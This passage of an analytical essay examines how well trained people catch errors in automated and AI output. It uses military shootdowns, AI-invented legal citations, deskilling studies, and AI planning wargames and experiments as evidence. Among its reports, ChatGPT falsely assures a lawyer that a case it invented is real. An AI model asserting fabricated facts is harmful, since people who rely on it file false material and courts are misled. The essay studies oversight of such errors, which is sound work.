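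The *Vincennes* crew had more preparation than the Patriot operators. They had trained with Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, but the ship had never been in battle. The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat near his own. That officer's replacement had not finished qualifying for the post, and Crist thought this had removed a check on the operators' reports.

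The adviser's experience may even have made the error less likely to be caught. The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on the adviser because he was good, and the adviser relied on his operators for the same reason. Similarly, if a respected major in a headquarters passes on a wrong march time from an AI draft, the colonel may check it less carefully than he would a lieutenant's figure.

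### What the Army and Navy taught operators to expect

Patriot and Aegis can both fire without human input, but Kahn and colleagues describe how the Army and Navy prepared people differently to use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may malfunction.

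The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned, or that the Army taught too much trust and the Navy too little. The scepticism it teaches wouldn't necessarily have saved the airliner either, because operators who doubt a machine can still have a rule that leads them to fire. The manual says that if time is short and the right identification reply doesn't come, sailors must assume the aircraft is an enemy.

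*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for both accidents on how the armed forces buy and develop software. The investigations give this view some support. The large screens on the *Vincennes* couldn't show altitude as it changed, so officers had to look for it on a smaller display. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board (2005) called for changes to software, displays and training to give operators more control.

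The Army changed its training so that trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley says that crews still move on before they become truly proficient, and that similar errors recur in tests when events don't follow the script.

Estimates of the Patriot system's danger to friendly aircraft also depend on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements by US crews hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000 flights. Neither figure shows how often crews doubted a wrong classification and held their fire, because those cases led to no accident to investigate.

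### Invented cases in court

Court records have the same gap, although the work they document is much more like staff work. Lawyers write long documents in a fixed format, under deadlines, and cite earlier cases to support their claims. Language models can produce such documents, sometimes with citations to cases that don't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

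In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience wrote a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The first lawyer usually worked in state courts and had little practice in the subject of this case, a federal claim about international air travel.

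In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited a made-up case to the High Court in London. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes another High Court case, in which a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

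Anyone who looked up the cases would have found nothing, so catching these errors did not require deep legal knowledge. The lawyers knew how to check but did not do so in time.

False statements about real cases are harder to catch than invented cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, opposing lawyers complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The primary care physicians who edited AI-drafted messages to patients without fixing the errors made a similar mistake.

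These records prove that trained people submit fluent errors, but they can't show how often. Charlotin lists cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list omits errors that nobody noticed, as well as filings in which a lawyer used AI and got everything right or caught the AI's mistakes before filing.

The public list of bad filings caught by courts could look the same whether the error rate was 0.4% or 4%. Suppose lawyers had filed a million documents written with AI, and the courts had caught 2,000 bad ones. If that was half of the bad filings, there would have been 4,000 in total, and the error rate would be 0.4%. If it was only one in twenty, there would have been 40,000, and the rate would be 4%.

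The growth of the list is also hard to interpret. Lawyers may be making more errors, more of them may be using AI, or judges and opponents may be checking more carefully. eDiscovery Today doubts the last explanation, because better checking would also have found many more cases from earlier years. But few people have a reason to recheck the citations in a finished case, so old errors could easily stay hidden.

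We also can't tell from the list whether expertise helps. The Guardian reports that most of the year's AI errors in court came from people without legal qualifications representing themselves. This could mean that lawyers are better at catching errors, or only that fewer of them rely on a chatbot for the law.

In court, opposing lawyers gain by finding a false citation, but a military staff has nobody who gains by finding its errors until the enemy exploits the plan. A headquarters could therefore make more errors than a court and still have fewer on record.

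### What pilots kept and what they lost

All these people had been trained to do the work without AI, but they might lose that ability after years of using it. Researchers have studied this possibility longest in aviation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. When the researchers turned off the automation, the pilots' skills at reading instruments and handling the controls were rusty but mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised flying without any automation.

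The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 flew the whole arrival and approach without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

The researchers also secretly disabled the instrument failure alerts, then made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed a problem when the altimeter failed, but five were not seen checking the other altimeters, which still worked. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven others. Pilots who noticed a problem didn't always work out its cause in time.

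Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing instead of letting their minds wander. This is plausible, but some people may simply be more distractible, with or without automation.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and no comparison group had flown without it, so some may always have been weak at navigation. The copilot in the simulator was also forbidden to point out mistakes, which made the task harder than a normal flight. But a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar split in pilots after four months without flying. Their manual skills lasted well, while their memory for procedures and their ability to track the flight declined.

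### Endoscopists before and after AI

A more recent study did measure performance before AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

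The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the three months before the centres introduced the AI with the three months after, when the centres used it for only some examinations, depending on the date.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
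| After AI arrived, examination without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, examination with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, though, and the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

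The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. In randomized trials, AI usually raises detection. Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 of these trials in 2024 and found an increase from about 37% to 45%. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection at the Polish centres in the second period. Or the doctors' own searching may have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it.

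Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may still have known what an adenoma looked like but fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark it. That habit may be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined in the meantime are no better off. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided.

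### Officers who start with AI

The pilots and endoscopists already had skills that could decline. An officer who joins a staff in 2026 may learn to plan while a language model writes the first draft. None of these studies tested people who had started that way, so what follows is inference.

Most staff work resembles the part of flying that the pilots did badly. Officers have to keep track of where units are, remember what has to happen next and notice when two pieces of information conflict. If those abilities need regular use, officers who learned to do the work without AI may lose some of them, and officers who always start from an AI draft may never fully acquire them.

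For 12 years, the Army trained Patriot control officers to concentrate mainly on ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills they needed to keep track of the aircraft around them had "atrophied". The officers had kept training and serving throughout, but the narrow focus of their training had limited what they could do.

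AI could also give a beginner more practice. A lieutenant who works out a river crossing, compares the result with a model's version and then measures which is right could get through ten problems in the time one used to take. This resembles Casner's advice to follow the automation actively. The benefit depends on the lieutenant doing both the calculation and the measurement, and a staff short of time will be tempted to skip them.

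Years of service would then be an even weaker sign of subject expertise than they are now. A colonel in 2045 may have approved thousands of march tables without ever calculating one, whereas today's colonels calculated march times by hand as captains, even if they have since forgotten some of the method.

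## How knowledge of doctrine could help or hinder officers

A colonel who has never calculated a march time may still know what a march table should contain. Staff training gives officers a lot of this knowledge of doctrine, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it helps them catch errors in AI drafts. There are arguments that it helps and arguments that it makes errors harder to see. Researchers have tested some of the premises of these arguments on other people and other material, but have not tested the rest.

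### An order with four errors

Suppose a brigade's planners have a language model turn their notes into an order for a dawn attack. The order has the Army's standard five paragraphs and reads well, but it contains four errors.

It gives 2nd Battalion the task of containing an enemy company in a village so that supply convoys can use the road through it. To contain an enemy force is to stop, hold or surround it, so the company would still be in the village and able to fire on the convoys. To make the road usable, the battalion would need to clear the village, which means removing the enemy from it. *FM 3-90-1* (2013), an Army tactics manual since replaced, warns that an attacker needs more combat power to clear an area than to contain the enemy there. An officer who changes "contain" to "clear" may therefore also have to reinforce the battalion with another company.

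1st Battalion has to drive 48 km to its assembly area, where it will prepare to attack. In the draft, its 120 vehicles set off at 0300 at 24 km/h, all arrive at 0500, and attack at 0515. The first vehicle arrives at 0500, after two hours. But 120 vehicles spaced 100 m apart form a 12 km column, which takes half an hour to pass any point at that speed. The last vehicle therefore arrives at 0530, and half of the battalion is still on the road at 0515.

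*Movement*, an appendix to an older Army manual, uses the same spacing and speed in its example and allows even more time. It adds a minute for every 25 vehicles and another if 13 or more are left over, which makes five minutes for 120 vehicles. It also leaves two minutes between companies, which adds six minutes if the battalion moves as four companies. The last vehicle would then arrive at 0541.

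The order doesn't mention that the route crosses a river after 30 km. Suppose the only bridge can carry one vehicle at a time and each takes a minute to cross. The first vehicle reaches the bridge at 0415. The last one crosses two hours later, with 18 km still to drive, and arrives at about 0700. An officer who had corrected 0500 to 0530 but overlooked the river would still be wrong by an hour and a half.

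The fourth error is a false belief about the enemy's reserve, a tank battalion. The draft describes it as tied down in the north, but it is free to move and can reach the brigade's objective in 40 minutes. The whole plan depends on this belief and would be sensible if it were true. In their Modern War Institute article, Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with an example: if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. The logic is valid, but the first statement is false.

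### How doctrine could protect an officer

Doctrine gives words exact meanings, so an officer who knows them can see when a task doesn't fit its purpose. A reader who takes "contain" in its everyday sense may wrongly assume that 2nd Battalion will control the village. This protection is an inference that nobody has tested on orders, and it has limits. An officer who notices the mismatch can't tell from it whether to change the task or the purpose, because the commander may want the village contained and the convoys sent another way. A model given the manuals may also apply the definitions more accurately than the officer does, and would then seldom make this kind of error.

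Doctrine also lists what an order should contain, which could help officers notice omissions. *Movement* calls for a reconnaissance party to check travel times, obstacles and bridge capacity before a march, and an officer who knows this will ask what the party found. The closest evidence is the scientist who spotted an omission in an answer about their own work, but that scientist knew the content, which is much more specific than a list of headings. A language model asked for a full order will rarely leave a heading empty, but a route reconnaissance section that names a start point and two road junctions can look complete while omitting the river.

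Planners also learn to test a plan. The tests in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* include whether the courses of action differ from each other and whether each addresses all the tasks. Another standard test is feasibility, which Hawkins and colleagues break down into questions with definite answers. Whether a unit can reach a place in time depends on the distance and how fast its vehicles can cross the terrain. Whether it has enough fuel also depends on distance and terrain. An officer who works through these questions will find the march error and probably the river.

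However, the test only gives officers questions to ask. An officer can still judge a plan feasible from a general impression, or look at the right figures without taking them in, as some students did in Manzey's research.

Doctrine gives officers a way to check even the belief about the reserve. Joint doctrine calls for a staff to wargame each course of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, and a staff that imagined the reserve driving south would see the plan fail. But three courses of action need six wargames, as Appleget, Kline and Burks point out in an article for the Center for International Maritime Security, and joint commands lack the time and people to do them all. If the staff also uses the same model to generate the enemy's most dangerous action, the model may again leave the reserve in the north.

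All of this assumes that officers know doctrine well and use it while they read. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, casts doubt on that. It reports a significant loss of units' ability to plan in detail, based on a decade of observations from deployed units and training centres. The report comes from trainers and describes whole units, so an officer in a weak staff may still know the terms perfectly. But it suggests that people can know the planning steps without being able to carry them out.

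### How doctrine could get in the way

A language model can put wrong content into correct doctrinal form, as the captains at Fort Polk reported from their exercise. Correct form suggests sound content when the two tend to improve together, but not when almost every draft has the correct form. If 95% of sound drafts and 95% of unsound ones follow the format, an officer who sees the correct format learns nothing about whether the draft is sound.

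The argument also depends on officers mistaking a familiar format for a sound plan. The laboratory experiments on easy reading and familiarity suggest that they might, but those experiments used trivia, and nobody has tested whether a correctly formatted five-paragraph order has the same effect on a major. Some majors will be wary of tidy orders because they have seen enough of them go wrong.

Finally, an officer who checks an order's format may neglect the enemy, the ground and the time available. He might correct a misnumbered annex and an out-of-date abbreviation, feel he has checked the order properly, and pass it on. This argument rests on reasoning rather than evidence, and the opposite is about as plausible. An officer who knows the format by heart doesn't have to think about it, so he can go straight to the sentence about the enemy reserve while a lieutenant is still working out where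 to look.

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, argues more broadly that doctrine can hinder officers, focusing more on a force's settled beliefs about how its enemies behave than on formats. Srivatsan argues that planners build these beliefs into an AI system, and its developers train it on history that reflects them. The system's output then seems to confirm what the planners already thought, while unlikely scenarios end up in annexes that commanders don't read. Under pressure, commanders accept whatever agrees with doctrine, because they have to justify departing from it but not following it.

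This version of the argument is harder to answer because it doesn't assume that anyone is careless. Suppose the model and the officer have learned from the same manuals that this enemy keeps its reserve in the north. The officer reads the model's sentence about the reserve attentively, compares it with what he knows and agrees. His agreement adds almost no evidence that the sentence is right, since both beliefs have the same source. The main objection is that, under doctrine, staffs should also consider the enemy's most dangerous action, so an officer who follows all of it has a reason to question the belief.

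Srivatsan's evidence is weaker than the reasoning. It comes from the 2026 war in which the United States and Israel fought Iran. Srivatsan believes that AI-supported planning underestimated Iran's willingness to attack the Gulf's energy industry, but the article doesn't document what the systems recommended or which warnings commanders rejected, and human analysts could have made the same mistake without AI. Srivatsan also argues that human review became a formality because the systems suggested 42 targets an hour, but the article doesn't give the number of reviewers. One reviewer would have had less than a minute and a half for each target, while ten sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes.

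### Which errors doctrine reveals and which it may hide

Both arguments can be right about different parts of the same order. The entries in this table are reasoned, because the order is invented.

| Error in the order | What knowledge of doctrine does | What else the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd Battalion contains a village it should clear | Reveals the mismatch between task and purpose | The commander's intention |
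| All 120 vehicles arrive at 0500 | Prompts the officer to ask when the last vehicle arrives | A short calculation |
| No river crossing | Prompts a question about reconnaissance, but may hide the gap if the section looks complete | A map and the condition of the bridge |
| Enemy reserve tied down in the north | Calls for a wargame, but may hide the error if the belief matches what the officer has learned | Recent intelligence |

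Partial knowledge of doctrine could be worse than good knowledge or none. *Movement* defines a column's arrival time as the moment its first vehicle reaches a point, and its completion time as the moment its last vehicle passes the end of the route. An officer who knows both terms will ask for the completion time. An officer who remembers only arrival time may see "arrival 0500", confirm that 48 km at 24 km/h takes two hours, and approve the line. A civilian who knows neither term might wonder how 120 vehicles could all arrive at once.

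Researchers could test the two arguments against each other by giving officers the same errors in both a correctly formatted order and plain notes. If correct formatting misleads officers, those who know doctrine best should miss more errors in the order than in the notes, especially the mistaken belief about the reserve. If knowing doctrine protects them, they should catch more errors than their colleagues in both versions and do best at spotting the misused task.

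### What staff colleges found with language models

Planning exercises are closer to real staff work than laboratory experiments are, but their organizers mostly report what somebody happened to notice. None of the exercises described here compared officers who knew doctrine well with officers who didn't.

One of the earliest trials of a language model in military planning took place at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how a volunteer team from Scale AI built a model called Hermes for the school's students, who were planning how to deter an adversary without fighting. The team loaded it with doctrine, academic work on deterrence and publicly available intelligence. Students asked it questions such as what a joint blockade is and how a certain country uses its diesel submarines.

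Jensen and Tadross report that Hermes was outstanding at questions about doctrine, but that language models tend to do poorly with distances and counting. If that pattern is typical, officers' knowledge of doctrine largely duplicates the model's strengths and does little to make up for its weaknesses. The team recorded the students' questions and discussed the model's answers with them, partly to see when its answers were made up. Jensen and Tadross conclude that proving a model wrong is still a job for people. But they don't report how many answers were wrong or how many of those the students caught, and Tadross worked for the company that built Hermes.

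The US Army War College has used a Scale AI product called Donovan in its wargames. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that, during a week-long game in late May 2025, Donovan guessed movement times from the available text instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and couldn't recall earlier rounds of work without careful management. The college's own wargaming specialists found these faults while evaluating the system for weaknesses, which a staff with an order to finish doesn't usually do.

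Two further exercises that July used a version of Donovan that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. On 18 July, a team on a course for theater army staff, who plan for a whole region such as the Pacific, took part in one of them. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

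The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game, when the plan reached those limits. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan had fixed the team's thinking in place and that the delay nearly made them lose the game.

These were staff officers on a planning course, yet their ordinary professional training did not lead them to catch the problem at once. It is less clear that the plan's doctrinal form misled them, since they may have been in a hurry or might have produced a similar plan without AI. The wargame exposed the error because it kept count of resources whether or not anyone checked them. Without a wargame, a staff might have discovered the shortage only when it carried out the plan.

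Donovan's failure on 1 July was to leave out Taiwan. Students on a basic course for Army strategists were using the model to draft policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan wasn't in the scenario either, and the students never mentioned it, as the lead facilitator pointed out at the end. The students had been willing to disagree with Donovan, but this didn't help them notice the missing subject. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation.

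Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that language models can't make the kind of leap a new situation requires. That is too strong a conclusion from one model in one exercise, and they themselves describe the evidence from both exercises as anecdotal. They also don't mention anyone asking Donovan what the proposals had left out. Answering that question would be much easier than raising Taiwan unprompted.

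*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is more encouraging. It describes a wargame on 12 November 2025 in which 32 officers worked with an unnamed language model that judged the result of each move. Staff and students had given the model doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables for estimating how many missiles would hit.

After each turn, the officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the model's output. They used the missile tables to correct overly optimistic loss estimates, and raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the size of enemy salvos. They also stopped the model from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supply had missed.

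Where the article explains how officers caught a wrong number, they had a table to compare it with. This supports checking against a reference, but it is weak evidence about whether knowing doctrine by heart works. The officers also could not have checked everything, because each turn produced 100 to 200 items of data. If the 16 officers in a group had divided these perfectly, each item would have received between 5 and 14 seconds of one person's attention. Instructors and students at the college wrote the article, and they report the corrections but not how many errors everyone missed.

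### The Air Force's machine-made plans

The US Air Force has published more figures than the staff colleges. In its 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, software teams built planning tools in about two weeks, and operators compared the tools' plans with plans made by people. The tools were a mix of custom-built software, and the Air Force has not named the models behind them, so the results apply more to machine-made plans in general than to text from language models.

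In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, people and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he describes the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, but doesn't explain who found them.

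A plan with the wrong sensor could pass every doctrinal test of completeness, because it has a target, an aircraft, a weapon, a sensor and a time. To notice the fault, an officer needs a weather report that forecasts cloud over the target and enough subject expertise to know that this sensor can't see through it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the same experiment more positively and says the software was about as accurate as people. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the difference in tone. The accounts are compatible, because people also make unworkable plans. The official release adds that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

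That figure suggests many of the bad plans had the same cause. An expert who finds such a fault and reports it to the developers can prevent hundreds of errors. Relying on experts to read each plan is impractical, because two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At one minute per plan, an officer would need five hours to read the plans for one problem.

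DASH-3 began that September. In an official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best machine tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that at least one tool therefore made fewer errors than the human planners.

The comparison sets the best machine against typical human performance, and the release doesn't give figures for the other tools or explain how the judges decided what was viable. Still, a gap of 49 points is too large to dismiss, and it changes what makes a good reviewer. Suppose officer C from the earlier example, who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, reviewed 100 plans from the best tool. She would reject about ten good plans to catch two of the three bad ones. If she replaced the rejected plans with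 her own and did no better than the people in DASH-3, about half of those replacements would fail.

Organizers watched for hallucinations during DASH-3 and observed none. But the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude had described. Operators trusted the tools more as they used them. One previously sceptical lieutenant called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Nobody reports whether she and her colleagues could identify the wrong plans.

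Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that another exercise in the series ended in September 2026. Even Scale AI, which sells these tools, complains in *Agentic Warfare* that experiments with AI in wargaming have produced promising pilots but too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or purchasing.

### When the obvious mistakes are gone

Some of the faults in these exercises came from the tools available at the time. Donovan guessed march times in May 2025 because it could not calculate them, and a model that can run a calculation program doesn't have to guess. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4o. In the invented order, a good model with the manuals and a digital map should get the task, the timing and probably the river right. It would still be wrong about the enemy reserve if the intelligence it received was wrong.

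We can only infer how this would affect an officer's checking, but a rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 older drafts each contain all four errors. Officers catch 80% of the first three kinds and 20% of the wrong beliefs about the enemy, so they catch 260 errors and miss 140. A better model then makes only the 100 errors about the enemy. Because officers now see almost nothing wrong from week to week, they relax, catching 10 of these errors and missing 90.

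The brigade's orders now contain 90 uncaught errors, down from 140, although the officers look far worse because their catch rate has fallen from 65% to 10%. The most dangerous kind of error gets through slightly more often, 90 times instead of 80. Whether the new arrangement is safer depends on how much worse it is to meet an unexpected tank battalion than to arrive late.

The experiments with reliable automation support the assumption that officers would relax. A misused task or an impossible timing could make an officer suspicious of the rest of the order, as an early automation failure did for Manzey's students. An order without such errors would give the officer no warning, even if its view of the enemy were just as poor.

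Knowledge of doctrine would then be much less useful as a check, since it is best at catching the errors that developers can remove most easily, but any harm it does would remain. Training could also go out of date. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners learn the limits of models by making them fail during the planners' own training. An officer who learned in 2025 that models can't do march tables may still be checking the march table in 2027, and may therefore spend less time on the enemy paragraph.

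Errors of judgment are also harder to identify as errors. The example stipulates that the reserve moves south, but a real intelligence officer has to decide on incomplete evidence, and the most reasonable belief available may turn out to be false. A reviewer who rejected every belief that could turn out to be false would leave the commander without a plan.

Srivatsan suggests a way to deal with this without knowing in advance who is right. Before an operation, the commander would commit to observable conditions that would show the plan's main assumptions to be false. A designated officer, free to bypass the normal chain of command, would certify that somebody had considered the dissenting view. The proposal is untested, but it fits planning methods that staffs already know. The brigade's order would list the belief about the reserve as an assumption and assign a scout team to watch the road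 south. If the scouts saw tanks on it at 0430, the brigade would have 45 minutes to change the plan before the attack.
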